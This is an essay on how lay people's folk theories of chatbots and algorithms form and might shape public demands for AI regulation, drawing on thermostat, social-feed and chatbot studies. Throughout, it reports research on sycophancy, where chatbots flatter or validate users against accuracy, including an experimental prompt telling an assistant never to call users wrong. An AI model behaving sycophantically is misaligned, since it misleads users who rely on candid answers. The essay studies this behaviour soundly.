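# How Lay Folk Theories of Language Models Shape Public Demands for AI Regulation

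## What is a folk theory, and why might it matter for regulation?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a kind of computer program that learns from examples. It trains on very large amounts of text and then produces new text piece by piece. Companies build LLMs into chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that people can talk to in ordinary language. Few users know how chatbots work, but most have some idea. They may think that the chatbot looks up its answers, that it has grown fond of them, or that the company behind it wants to flatter its customers. Researchers call this kind of informal explanation a folk theory. People use folk theories to predict what a thing will do and to decide how to act towards it, which can include asking the government to restrict it. It is an open question how much folk theories of chatbots affect the rules the public wants, and whether mistaken ones lead legislators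 to write bad rules.

The anthropologist Willett Kempton defined "folk theory" in a study of home heating, *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986). An explanation is "folk" if a social group shares it and its members pick it up from everyday experience or from each other. It is a "theory" if it uses abstractions that apply to many similar cases, allows predictions and guides behavior. Kempton contrasts folk theories with "institutionalized" theories, which specialists use and learn from scientific literature or controlled experiments. Because the distinction is about where an explanation comes from, a folk theory can be true.

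A folk theory differs from an attitude because it includes a claim about how something works. "I don't trust chatbots" expresses only a feeling, while "chatbots flatter you because the company earns more when you keep talking" names a cause. Someone who believes the second statement can predict that a chatbot will flatter less if its company earns nothing from long conversations, and can identify the company's incentive as the thing to change. Psychologists who study AI make the same distinction. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* uses the phrase "Theory of Machine" for people's beliefs about how intelligent systems work, what information they use and what they can do, and notes that most research has instead asked whether people trust algorithms more or less than other humans.

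### The thermostat as a valve

Kempton chose thermostats because nobody has to study them at school, yet many people adjust one more than once a day and must be following some principle. The study used general interviews about energy with 30 Michigan households, more detailed interviews about warmth and thermostats with 12 people, and two years of automatic recordings of thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey townhouses.

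Kempton inferred two theories from the interviews. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it steady. The furnace runs at a constant rate, so turning the dial far up only makes it run longer. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat comes out, as a tap controls water. Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially correct.

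The clearest valve theorist was Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties. He compared the thermostat to a car's gas pedal, which gives more power the further you push it. If he came in cold, he might turn the dial up high to get a lot of hot air quickly and turn it down later. His account was coherent. He thought that a house stays at an even temperature only when the heat coming in equals the heat leaking out, and that he had to balance the two himself. Kempton estimated from the 12 interviews and two small studies by others that between a quarter and a half of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. In one of those studies, 62% of the residents of 38 new houses in Wales said that a cold house would warm up sooner with the thermostat at full.

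The mistaken valve theory served its holders rather well. A person who comes into a cold house still feels cold after the air has reached the right temperature, because walls and clothing warm more slowly, so setting the dial too high for a while does bring comfort sooner. Valve theorists also expect a higher setting to burn more fuel, which it does, though for a different reason. One woman's husband, who held the feedback theory, wrongly concluded that turning the heat down at night saves nothing because the furnace must reheat the house in the morning. Kempton feared that converting the country to the feedback theory might waste more energy than it saved. Similarly, proving that a public theory of AI is false does not prove that the conduct it recommends is bad.

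The study shows two more things that matter for chatbots. First, folk theories are hard to dislodge. Under questioning, Bill worked out a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace switched itself on and off, but seven months later he said he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits. Second, people do not always know they have a theory. Bill called himself ignorant about thermostats while describing in detail how they worked, so a survey that asked only whether he understood them would have missed the theory he acted on.

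The weak point is the link between theory and behavior, because a person can hold a theory and seldom act on it. In one of the New Jersey houses, somebody moved the dial at least hourly whenever anyone was awake, as a valve theorist would. But Kempton had not interviewed the people in the recorded houses, and he conceded that a quarrel over the temperature could produce the same pattern. Bill himself sometimes left the dial alone because he felt that blasting the heat was sinful. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* followed 47 flats for a year and found that about a quarter of households made little or no use of their heating controls.

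*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how people interpret nonsensical chatbot replies. Users with a computer-science background or long experience with LLMs treated such a reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model was acting on its own, found it uncanny and came away with a more general fear of AI. Both groups saw the same kind of fault but brought different theories to it.

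### Experts hold folk theories too

The psychologist Zhicheng Lin argues that experts can hold folk theories too. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) uses "folk" to describe the mode of explanation, however sophisticated the speaker, so one researcher or policymaker can hold both informal and technical accounts. The phrase "stochastic parrots", for example, began as shorthand for a broad scholarly critique of large models. In Lin's view, it becomes a folk theory when people take it out of that argument and use it as a complete description of what an LLM is. Lin finds similar mistakes in the AI policies of scientific publishers, some of which treat a chatbot's training cutoff date as the limit of what it can know, although many products can look up newer material.

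Specialists also have folk theories about the public. *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006) examines the belief, common among scientists and policymakers at the time, that nanotechnology would meet the same public resistance as genetically modified crops unless its promoters behaved differently. People in the field were generalizing from one case, and they passed the belief around because it helped them decide what to do next. A legislator who believes that chatbots will "do what social media did" is reasoning the same way, and may be right. An engineer's offhand remark about why a model flatters people is also a folk theory until somebody tests it.

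### How a chatbot comes to answer

Judging any theory of chatbots requires a rough picture of how they produce a reply. Lin gives a minimal one in four steps.

1. **Pretraining.** The model learns to predict the next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word, in a very large corpus. At each prediction the training procedure computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if *p* was one in a hundred. The procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the penalty smaller. The model ends up with probabilities for possible continuations. It does not hold a table of finished answers.

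2. **Preference tuning.** Developers gather judgments of which responses are better, from people or from other models that stand in for them, and train the model further so that highly rated responses become more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lin stresses that this changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so there is no neutral model underneath with a removable filter on top.

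3. **System prompt and product features.** The company places standing instructions, the system prompt, before every conversation, and adds features such as web search, safety filters and a memory of earlier chats. A system prompt can change a chatbot's manner without any further training. For an experiment, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) used a prompt that told the assistant to make users feel validated, never to call them wrong and to back down whenever they objected.

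4. **Generation.** The model takes in the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents that the product has fetched, and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Because the choice usually involves some chance, the same question can bring different replies. The weights stay fixed throughout.

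A user sees only the finished reply, so they cannot tell whether an ingratiating tone comes from the training text, the ratings used in preference tuning, a line of the system prompt, or several of these together. These causes need different remedies. A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but it may need new training to remove a habit learned through preference tuning.

The main example below is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when accuracy or the user's interest calls for something else. Suppose a man cancels on a friend at the last minute for the third time, then asks a chatbot whether the friend is overreacting. A sycophantic chatbot would tell him that his feelings are valid and that he has every right to protect his time, while a candid one would bring up the other two cancellations. Researchers have found a similar pattern in responses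 to posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) reports that human commenters often pointed out the questioner's fault, whereas GPT-4-class models tended to offer empathy and pass over the wrongdoing.

Researchers define sycophancy in somewhat different ways. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) defines it as a tendency to match the user's stated or implied beliefs, "often" at the expense of truth, which would include some agreement that does not reduce accuracy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines it broadly as unwarranted agreement and lists the different ways studies have measured it, as agreement with false claims, endorsement of the user's side in a personal conflict, support for the user's existing politics, or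 failure to question the user's framing of a problem. Results from one of these measures may not hold for another.

### From a theory to a law

A mistaken folk theory of sycophancy could end up in a statute, but only if at least three things happened first. People would need a theory of why chatbots flatter them. They would have to use it to decide who is to blame and what would help. And the remedy would have to become a public demand.

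Climate policy offers a loose precedent. A few years after the thermostat study, Kempton's *American Lay Conceptions of Global Warming* described 14 long interviews, most of them in a New Jersey township. People had heard of the greenhouse effect but understood it through things they already knew about, mainly the hole in the ozone layer and ordinary air pollution. So they blamed spray cans, and proposed filters and stricter pollution controls that would have done little about carbon dioxide. Some had learned at school that trees make oxygen and feared that cutting down forests would leave nothing to breathe. *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (Bostrom, Morgan and colleagues, 1994) found much the same confusions and proposed remedies. Kempton added that the federal government at the time had a large, underfunded tree-planting program and no policy on energy use, a combination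 closer to the lay theory than to the scientific one. This resemblance doesn't show that lay beliefs shaped the policy, because a government that simply wanted to avoid taxing fuel would have planted trees too.

To show that people hold a theory of what causes a chatbot's behavior, researchers need evidence that people do more than repeat a phrase. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected Reddit users' explanations of ChatGPT's sycophancy, which included RLHF, deliberate corporate design for business advantage, and an alignment feature that developers had built in to make the model behave well. But Reddit users don't represent the public, and an interview can prompt someone to form a theory. Bill told Kempton that he had no feedback theory "until your questioning forced it upon me". Better evidence would come from a representative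 sample whose members give coherent answers and recognize the theory as theirs. *Mental models of climate policy among the public* came close to this with 1,200 people. It diagrammed each person's causal beliefs, and respondents rated their own diagrams as highly accurate.

How people explain a problem can influence whom they blame and which policies they support. In interviews about manipulative chatbot behavior, *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) found that people's explanations influenced whether they blamed the model, its designers or themselves. *Relationships Between Theoretically Derived Short-Term Outcomes and Support for Policy* analyzes 2014 survey data on obesity. People who attributed weight gain to people's surroundings were more likely to hold business and government responsible for solving the problem (a standardized coefficient of 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match), and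 those who held them responsible were more likely to support new policies (0.27). The full statistical model accounted for 21% of the variation in support. In a study of 400 people, Powell, of Arizona State University, found that participants' theories of climate change predicted their positions on policy.

These are correlations, and the causation may run the other way. Beiser-McGrath, in *Policy conflict between political elites shapes mass environmental beliefs*, used a survey in New Delhi to argue that political fights over a policy change what people believe about the causes of the problem. Someone who already dislikes technology companies may adopt whichever theory of chatbots puts the companies in the wrong. To test the direction, researchers have to change people's causal beliefs and see whether their policy demands change too. *When and why causal beliefs predict policy support*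 did this for other policy questions in six studies from 2026, with 10,728 participants in total. It found that causal beliefs affected support only when they were specific and corresponded to the policy. If that holds for AI, a vague belief that chatbots are "black boxes" should have little effect on support for any particular bill, while the belief that companies tune chatbots to flatter people could well raise support for a ban on such tuning.

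A wrong theory may also have no effect on how strongly people demand regulation. Steratore (2019) found that Americans badly underestimated how long carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere but still strongly supported action on the climate. A theory about chatbots could likewise change which rules people want without changing how much regulation they want, so researchers need to ask about both.

Testing the last link, from demand to law, requires documents more than surveys: bill texts, the findings legislators attach to them, hearing testimony and plaintiffs' complaints. Good evidence would show that sponsors gave the theory as their reason and that the rule would have been different had they believed something else. Lobbying, a widely reported death or an older statute that was easy to copy could each produce the same law. People who wrongly think a thermostat works like a valve can still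 keep a house warm, and a law based on a wrong theory of chatbots could also work. Researchers therefore need to check separately whether the law works, based on what actually makes chatbots behave as they do.

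## How do people form theories about algorithms they cannot see?

Bill, Kempton's valve theorist, knew that he had a thermostat, but many social media users don't know that an algorithm, a set of rules that a computer follows, picks and orders the posts in their feeds. A feed is the stream of posts that someone sees on opening a site such as Facebook. Users see neither the rules nor the posts that the algorithm left out. In the mid-2010s, researchers began to study how people make sense of feeds. Their work is the closest precedent for studying how people understand chatbots, whose users also see only the output.

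### Finding out that there is an algorithm

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, brought 40 Facebook users from around Champaign, Illinois, into a lab for one to three hours each. They chose people who roughly matched the US population in gender, age, race and income. Among other things, they asked participants whether a public story posted by an imaginary friend would appear in their feed. The researchers concluded from such answers that 25 of the 40 did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. These people thought they missed stories because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

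The researchers then opened FeedVis, a program they had written, which listed everything a participant's friends had recently posted beside the posts Facebook had shown. Eleven of the 25 participants discovered that they had misjudged their friends. One had assumed that a friend with family troubles had closed her account. Another had never seen a certain person post and had concluded that they weren't close. These participants had no theory of the algorithm, so they had attributed its effects to what their friends wanted or felt.

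Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray got a very different figure the same year. *The algorithmic imaginary* (Bucher, 2016) reports that 75% of their 464 survey respondents did not think they saw everything their friends posted, and only 8% thought they did. Part of the gap may come from the wording. Rader and Gray asked directly whether the feed showed every post, which hints that it might not, while the question about Sarah was a weaker hint. Estimates of how many people know about a hidden mechanism can depend heavily on how researchers ask.

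Eslami's participants who knew about the filter opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the others, and everyone who knew had tried at least one setting that changes the feed. They had not been members noticeably longer and did not have noticeably more friends. Eslami and colleagues infer that people learn about an algorithm by actively using the system. The influence could also run the other way, since someone who already knows about the filter has more reason to look for the settings.

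### Where the theories come from

Eslami's group published the theories themselves a year later, in *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016). They found ten theories in interviews with 40 users, who had formed them in several ways. Some people thought the feed favored the friends and topics they interacted with, others that Facebook tried to balance different kinds of friends and posts, and others that posts were selected at random.

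Some people start to theorize about an algorithm when it surprises them. Taina Bucher, then a media researcher at the University of Copenhagen, spent nine months searching Twitter for personal remarks about Facebook's algorithm, wrote to 47 of the people who had made them, and interviewed 25 of them by email. They had generally noticed the algorithm when it seemed to go wrong. Lena, a Democrat in New York, kept getting conservative posts from people she had known at school in Texas, along with a suggestion that she "poke" her ex-boyfriend. She concluded that the algorithm was misjudging what she wanted. Accurate results can also surprise people. Jessa, who was sleeping on a leaking air mattress, saw an advertisement for air mattresses and asked on Twitter how Facebook knew. *ChatGPT in the public eye* (Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues, 2024) cites research on people who saw advertisements about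 private matters they had never shared and wondered whether their devices were listening. Surprise is probably overrepresented in Bucher's sample, because people who tweet about an algorithm have usually just had an odd experience with it.

People form some of these theories by comparison. Of the 15 people in Eslami's study who knew about the filter, 12 had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others. A few had checked a friend's own page and found posts missing from their feed. Seven had reasoned that hundreds of friends must post more than anyone could read. In DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues' *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), a man compared his Instagram recommendations, all weightlifting videos, with his brother's, a mixture of cats and wrestling. He traced the wrestling to a single post his brother had once liked. An exchange student from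 Singapore saw no sign that Instagram favored her American friends' posts over those from home, so she ruled out location as a factor.

People also form theories by deliberately testing an algorithm, and most of Bucher's interviewees had experimented with Facebook. Michael, an independent musician, believed that few people would see a post unless it attracted likes and comments within about ten minutes, so he chose the day and wording of his posts accordingly. When the announcement of his new album failed anyway, he was frustrated. He also suspected that Facebook showed only posts that people had paid to promote. A student in the 2018 interviews noticed that Instagram's search results depended on hashtags, the keywords people attach to posts. He added hashtags to his photos, got more attention and concluded that they were the main factor in who saw a post. Neither man could control for other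 factors, so a better photo or a quieter evening could have produced the same result. DeVito and colleagues point out that the hashtag theory was good enough for the student's purposes whether or not it was right, as the valve theory was for many people with cold houses.

People get theories about algorithms from other people and the news. Rachel, a journalist, learned about Facebook's algorithm from the *Washington Post* and then watched her feed for signs of it. One of DeVito's participants suspected that likes and comments affected what she saw, so she tested this and asked friends. She became sure when her boyfriend told her the same thing, which he had read on Reddit. News coverage also lets people form theories from events they did not experience. In December 2014, Facebook's "year in review" feature showed Eric Meyer a picture of his daughter, who had died that year, and the press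 covered the story widely. One of Bucher's interviewees left Facebook over it. Another concluded that algorithms lack the judgment a person would have used.

Some people base their theories on the company's own statements and the design of its product. One participant in the 2018 interviews had read Facebook's help pages. Another reasoned that because each post had a button for hiding similar content, content must affect the ranking. Eslami and colleagues doubt that many people learn much from help pages, because users don't know the pages exist and the pages explain too little.

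Some people form theories by analogy. Seven of Eslami's participants ran a Facebook page or group, and all seven knew about the filter. Facebook shows page managers how many people each post reached. The managers saw that some posts reached more people than others and assumed that Facebook treated their personal posts the same way.

People often combine these sources and then add an assumption about motive. One of DeVito's interviewees thought that Instagram put celebrities and verified accounts first because it earned money from them, and built a longer theory around this that included how often people post and where they are. A feed doesn't show Instagram's motives, so this part of the theory came from the interviewee's idea of what companies want. The popular claim that companies make chatbots agreeable on purpose, to keep people using them, also assumes a motive. Such inferences may be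 correct, but watching the output is not enough to establish them.

### How theories change

DeVito and colleagues also tested how firmly people held their theories. Their 28 participants were 19 to 25 years old, mostly students, and each discussed the site they posted to most. The interviewer wrote each factor a participant had mentioned on a card, then asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the site chose an audience for a post. Next, the interviewer added cards with factors from earlier research and asked the participant to revise the arrangement.

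The researchers classed 17 of the 28 theories as malleable and 8 as rigid, and could not classify the other 3. One participant, who claimed to understand 10 to 20 percent of how Facebook's feed worked, tripled the number of factors in their theory. Another stated a theory as fact but called it guesswork when challenged. A participant with a rigid theory rejected every new card and insisted on trusting personal observation. People with rigid theories tended to have built them from what they saw on the site, with little input from others. If that pattern holds more widely, people who work out a theory alone may be harder to correct than people who pick one up from a friend.

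But changing a card arrangement during an interview is easy. Although the interviewers said they did not know how the sites really worked, a stack of new cards still suggests that something is missing. Such a revision may not last, and Bill's did not.

Eslami's group followed up by email two to six months after the lab visits. Thirty of the 40 participants replied, and 83% of those said they now used Facebook differently. Ten had changed how they interacted with friends to influence what they saw, for example by liking posts more selectively. One had stopped using Facebook because she felt lied to. Yet 24 of the 30 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. Reactions had also softened during the lab sessions. Nineteen participants were unhappy or angry when they saw the missing posts, but more than half of all participants came to appreciate the filter once they saw that much of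 what it hid was trivial. When allowed to redesign the feed, participants moved an average of only 17% of posts between "shown" and "hidden". The study had no control group, and the changes in behavior are self-reported. Still, it suggests that some of the anger people express in a survey just after learning of a hidden mechanism may not last.

Unlike a theory about a thermostat, a theory about an algorithm can also change the system it describes. Bucher uses "algorithmic imaginary" for how people think about what algorithms are, what they should be and how they function, and for what those ideas lead people to do. Lucas, an engineer in Bucher's study, went out of his way to like and comment on friends' posts because he thought this would spread them further. Facebook's algorithm learns from what users do, so if enough people act on a theory, their behavior becomes part of the data it learns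 from. Bucher argues for this effect but did not measure it.

### From theories to protest

In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would soon rank tweets by relevance to each user instead of showing them in chronological order. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, in *Algorithms ruin everything* (2017), collected 102,827 English-language tweets from the five days of the protest. They labeled a random 10,050 by hand and trained software on those to label the rest. In the hand-labeled set, 68% of the tweets were negative and fewer than 1% were positive.

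Only 23% of the hand-labeled tweets expressed any theory of the algorithm, even under a broad definition that included opinions about its consequences. About a third of these 2,321 tweets treated the algorithm as an unspecified force that would do something to Twitter. Slightly fewer described it only as the opposite of a chronological feed, and 5% said it would work like Facebook. The remaining 717, about 7% of all the hand-labeled tweets, said it would select for popularity, Twitter's own interests or a guess at what the user wanted to see. Few of the protesters had voiced a theory by Kempton's stricter standard, which requires a theory to allow predictions.

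Many users expected tweets in time order, which they relied on to follow sports, breaking news or live commentary, and thought they were about to lose it. Detailed theories tended to go with detailed complaints. Among tweets that called the change a money grab and also stated a theory, 69% said that Twitter would show people what Twitter wanted them to see. But the two labels overlap, because accusing Twitter of greed already implies most of that theory. DeVito and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have started with what they feared losing and then found a theory to fit.

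In 2017, they wrote that the BuzzFeed report was false and that Twitter had added only small features to promote relevant tweets. Twitter did later move to a ranked feed. They also recall the earlier introduction of Facebook's News Feed, when users who had expected their posts to stay on certain pages objected. Facebook apologized, reworked the feed and relaunched it. In both cases, a large group made demands of a company without a shared, detailed account of how the system worked. Strong public feeling about chatbots would not, by itself, show that a particular theory was behind it.

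### What the feed studies leave open

Most of these samples are small, and some participants selected themselves. DeVito recruited with flyers on and around a university campus, Bucher's interviewees had already tweeted about Facebook's algorithm, and the #RIPTwitter users had chosen to join a protest. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, ran larger studies, with 3,375, 1,547 and 1,597 people. They collected the metaphors people used for Facebook's and Twitter's feeds, then identified the underlying theories with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups answers that tend to go together. This approach gives less detail, since a metaphor reveals less about the causes a person has in mind than an hour of Bill's explanations.

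The research method also affects how elaborate the theories look. DeVito and colleagues found less detailed theories in tweets than Eslami's group had found in interviews. They suggest that an interview may draw out a causal theory, while a tweet shows the vaguer idea a person usually holds. That vaguer idea may better predict how someone would answer a poll question about regulation.

None of these studies was designed to measure what laws people wanted. The nearest evidence is a disagreement among Eslami's participants. Nine thought that Facebook should not decide what they saw, while a few thought that a free service could do what it wanted. Both groups had just learned the same facts about the filter. They disagreed about what the company owed them, which a better theory of the algorithm would not have settled.

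### What is different about a system that talks

Users can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, which they can't do when a feed hides a friend's post, but the chatbot's reply may not describe the real cause. The model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, and normally has no record of its own training to consult. If the man who kept canceling on his friend asks the chatbot why it took his side, it may say that it wanted to be supportive, because people often give that reason, when the cause was preference tuning or the system prompt. The chatbot might also answer correctly, since its training text probably included descriptions of how companies train chatbots, but the user can't tell whether it has.

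Sycophancy makes the problem worse. If the man asks whether the company built the chatbot to flatter him, a sycophantic chatbot may agree. It may agree just as readily with someone who suggests that the flattery is an accident of training. Each would leave with a theory that the chatbot had seemed to confirm.

Surprise may also be less likely to prompt theories about chatbots. The 34 participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* compared manipulative replies with neutral ones. They readily spotted invasions of privacy and unsupported agreement, but often saw flattery and politeness as normal chatbot behavior. Someone who finds flattery normal has no reason to explain it until a news story or a friend brings it up. But testing is easier than it was for Michael. A user can describe the same quarrel twice, once from each side, and see whether the chatbot agrees with both. They would have to repeat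 the test several times because replies vary by chance, and a product that remembers earlier chats could skew the result.

People also have more to compare a chatbot with. Lin cites research in which users confused a chatbot's way of generating text with a search engine's way of finding it. A chatbot also resembles a person. Eslami's participants, who didn't know about the filter, had attributed its effects to the intentions of the people they could see, and in a chat the user can see only the chatbot. Users may also compare chatbots with social media. Some feed users already believed that companies ranked posts for profit, and they could easily apply that idea to chatbots. Cohen and colleagues studied 368,359 tweets about ChatGPT from February to June 2023 and found criticism of its fairness, its transparency and what it could generate. But they sorted tweets by topic, not by causal explanation,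 so their data can't show whether people had applied their theories of feeds to ChatGPT.

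## What do people believe about how chatbots work?

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the firm Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults about AI. Some of the multiple-choice questions tested whether people knew how AI works. The institute wrote mainly about attitudes but published its full dataset, and the education researcher Punya Mishra analyzed the knowledge questions in *How do people think AI works?* (2026).

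One survey question was about what AI does when it responds to a prompt, the text that a user types in. Some 45% of respondents said that it looks up the exact answer in a database, 28% that it uses learned patterns to guess which words should come next, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a human in the background writes each answer. Only the answer about guessing words counted as correct. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing that answer and 44% choosing the database.

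Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Fewer (39%) knew that AI learns to write by reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers wrote rules for it and 23% thought that people typed in answers to millions of questions. At least 11% of the sample must have known that AI learns from text and still chosen a wrong answer about how it replies, perhaps because they assumed that it stores what it reads.

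The four shares for the question about replies add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not answer "not sure", although 42% of them had never used a chatbot. Random guessing would give each answer about 25%, and the 28% share for word prediction is within the poll's margin of error (3.2 points) of that. The poll is therefore weak evidence that even 28% of Americans think chatbots predict words. The 45% share for the database is too high to come from random guessing, but it could include people who had never thought about the question and picked the most familiar answer.

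Mishra also reports that only 51% knew that AI "hallucinating" means making things up. 21% thought it means that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions overwhelm it. But people can know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing the word. In a US survey of 1,503 people from May 2025, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found that 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

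### Is the "correct" answer correct?

The database answer is wrong about the model itself, which stores weights and has no table of answers. But by August 2025 many chatbots also searched the web and passed what they found to the model. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) taught participants that chatbots rely on both training data and live search. In its comprehension test, the correct answer to one question was a chatbot that searches the internet and uses what it finds. Someone who knew that chatbots search the web could reasonably have picked the database as the nearest option in the Searchlight poll.

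Many respondents had probably seen such a system. In the same month, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,153 US adults found that 65% at least sometimes came across AI summaries in search results. The word "exact" in the lookup theory is still wrong, because a model that has fetched the right page composes its own sentences about it and can make mistakes.

Two of the other "wrong" answers also contain some truth. Companies write instructions for their chatbots in the system prompt, though they don't write the replies. People also write example answers for training. Lin describes a stage called instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on curated pairs of instructions and responses. The 23% who thought that people typed in answers were describing a real part of training, though not the main one.

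The "correct" answer is incomplete. "Guessing" suggests that the model has little basis for its choice, but a well-trained model can give the right next word a probability close to 1. The answer also leaves out everything a company adds around the model. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connects a language model to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while LLMs without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Someone who knew only that LLMs guess the next word would have no reason to expect this difference.

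### Six half-truths

"LLMs are just next-token predictors" (a token is a word or piece of a word) is the first of Lin's six misconceptions. So a respondent who chose the correct answer in the Searchlight poll, and took it for the whole story, would hold a misconception on Lin's account. Lin argues that each of the six begins with something true and goes wrong by blurring one of four distinctions:

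- between pretraining and the finished product;
- between the probabilities a model has learned and any single reply drawn from them;
- between three places where information can sit, namely the weights, the text of the current conversation, and separate storage such as logs and user profiles;
- between competence, which is doing tasks well, and agency, which is having beliefs, desires and intentions.

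| Misconception | What it gets right | What it blurs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs are just autocomplete, or "stochastic parrots" | Pretraining does teach a model to predict the next piece of text | Pretraining and the finished product |
| LLMs give the average of the internet | A model does learn the probabilities of different continuations from its corpus | Learned probabilities and a single reply |
| LLMs just memorize their training text | Models compress that text and sometimes repeat passages word for word | Weights, conversation and storage |
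| A chatbot remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during use, but a product may store earlier chats | Weights, conversation and storage |
| RLHF is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Training and the finished product |
| LLMs think like humans, or understand nothing | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Competence and agency |

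The third misconception is close to the lookup theory, and Lin finds it in the AI policies of scientific publishers. SAGE warns authors that LLMs could reproduce significant chunks of existing text without citing the source. That does happen, but Lin thinks the warning encourages people to picture a lookup table and overlook a more common problem, that a model can paraphrase someone's argument without credit.

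Lin is less persuasive on the fourth. The American Psychological Association tells authors that the organization running a generative AI system will likely have access to whatever they enter. Lin objects that this depends on the product, because companies store and reuse data in different ways. But a psychologist can't easily check what a company keeps, so it is sensible to assume that the company will store and reuse any confidential notes.

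The publishers' policies Lin examined contain no example of the fifth misconception. Lin illustrates it instead with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the company's official app, filters interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A person who saw a reply vanish might wrongly conclude that the underlying model was uncensored, but training had also built some of the censorship into the weights. Independent groups later reduced it by training the model further or editing the weights, and the model kept most of its ability to reason.

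Lin's list of common errors is an argument, and Lin did not count how many people make each one. The sixth misconception is also partly disputed. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science say that LLMs cannot replicate "human creative and critical thinking", and Lin fairly replies that this depends on the task. But Lin also says that current models lack phenomenal consciousness, meaning felt experience such as pain, while *AI and Consciousness* (2026) says that uncertainty dominates the science.

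### Theories in users' own words

Multiple-choice questions can only show which theory people prefer from a list. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to find out how laypeople explain chatbots for themselves. Their theories covered a chatbot's sources of knowledge and workings, its characteristics, and what users can expect of it. People formed these theories by drawing conclusions from their own use, comparing chatbots with familiar objects, and interpreting terms such as "machine learning". Facebook and Instagram users had also relied on experience and comparison, but relying on technical terms is more distinctive and can mislead. Someone who takes "learning" in its everyday sense could easily conclude that a chatbot learns from every chat, which is half of Lin's fourth misconception. Li and colleagues found that people's theories shaped the strategies they used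 with chatbots.

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students at King's College London to research a cooking ingredient and plan a weekend trip using Copilot, the web-searching assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser. The students wrote prompts in conflicting ways, each based on a belief about how Copilot produced its answers. Some wrote long prompts because they thought a detailed question brings a detailed answer. Others kept theirs short because they thought Copilot missed things in long ones, and others wrote as they would to a person. They had learned mainly by trial and error, with some help from friends and social media, and none mentioned guidance from Microsoft.

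Many of the students thought that if they asked the same question again later, they would get the same answer, as long as Copilot's sources had not changed. This follows from a lookup theory, but chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. The researchers may have encouraged the theory a little by starting each session with a demonstration in which Copilot fetched the day's weather.

When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, the students often blamed their own prompts, so they had little reason to hold the company responsible.

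People may also adopt a theory because they lack other words. *Where Information Comes From*, a study by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), found that interviewees in the United States and India had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information, so they spoke of "thinking" and "reading". An interviewee who says that a chatbot "read" an article may mean only that the article affected its answer.

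People also have theories about how chatbots connect to other services. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, interviewed 21 people and found four such theories, which differed in the role they gave the chatbot. Participants had simpler and more consistent theories of ChatGPT's connections to other services than of Gemini's connections to Google's own services. They also trusted ChatGPT's connections more and had fewer concerns about them.

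### What people compare AI with

The largest collection of lay descriptions comes from Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*. In each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, they surveyed about 1,000 Americans, asking for the best metaphor for how AI works and why they chose it. After discarding replies that seemed to be written by ChatGPT, they had 11,790. They used software to group the metaphors by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into 20.

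The most common metaphors for AI were a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). Another 5% compared it to a library or an encyclopedia, and only 0.5% called it a thief. About 14% therefore came up with a metaphor for looking things up, far fewer than the 45% who picked the database in the Searchlight poll. The comparison is rough because the questions and dates differ, but it suggests that more people accept the lookup theory when they see it than would offer it themselves.

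Cheng and colleagues also measured how human-like each metaphor was. They had a language model estimate how probable "he" or "she" would be in place of "AI" in the sentence, compared with "it":

A = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

A metaphor counted as human-like if it scored above zero. "AI is a teacher" qualifies because "he is a teacher" is a much more probable sentence than "it is a teacher". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while those with computers, search engines and mirrors became less common. The metaphors also became warmer on a similar automatic measure, while the competence they implied fell by 8%.

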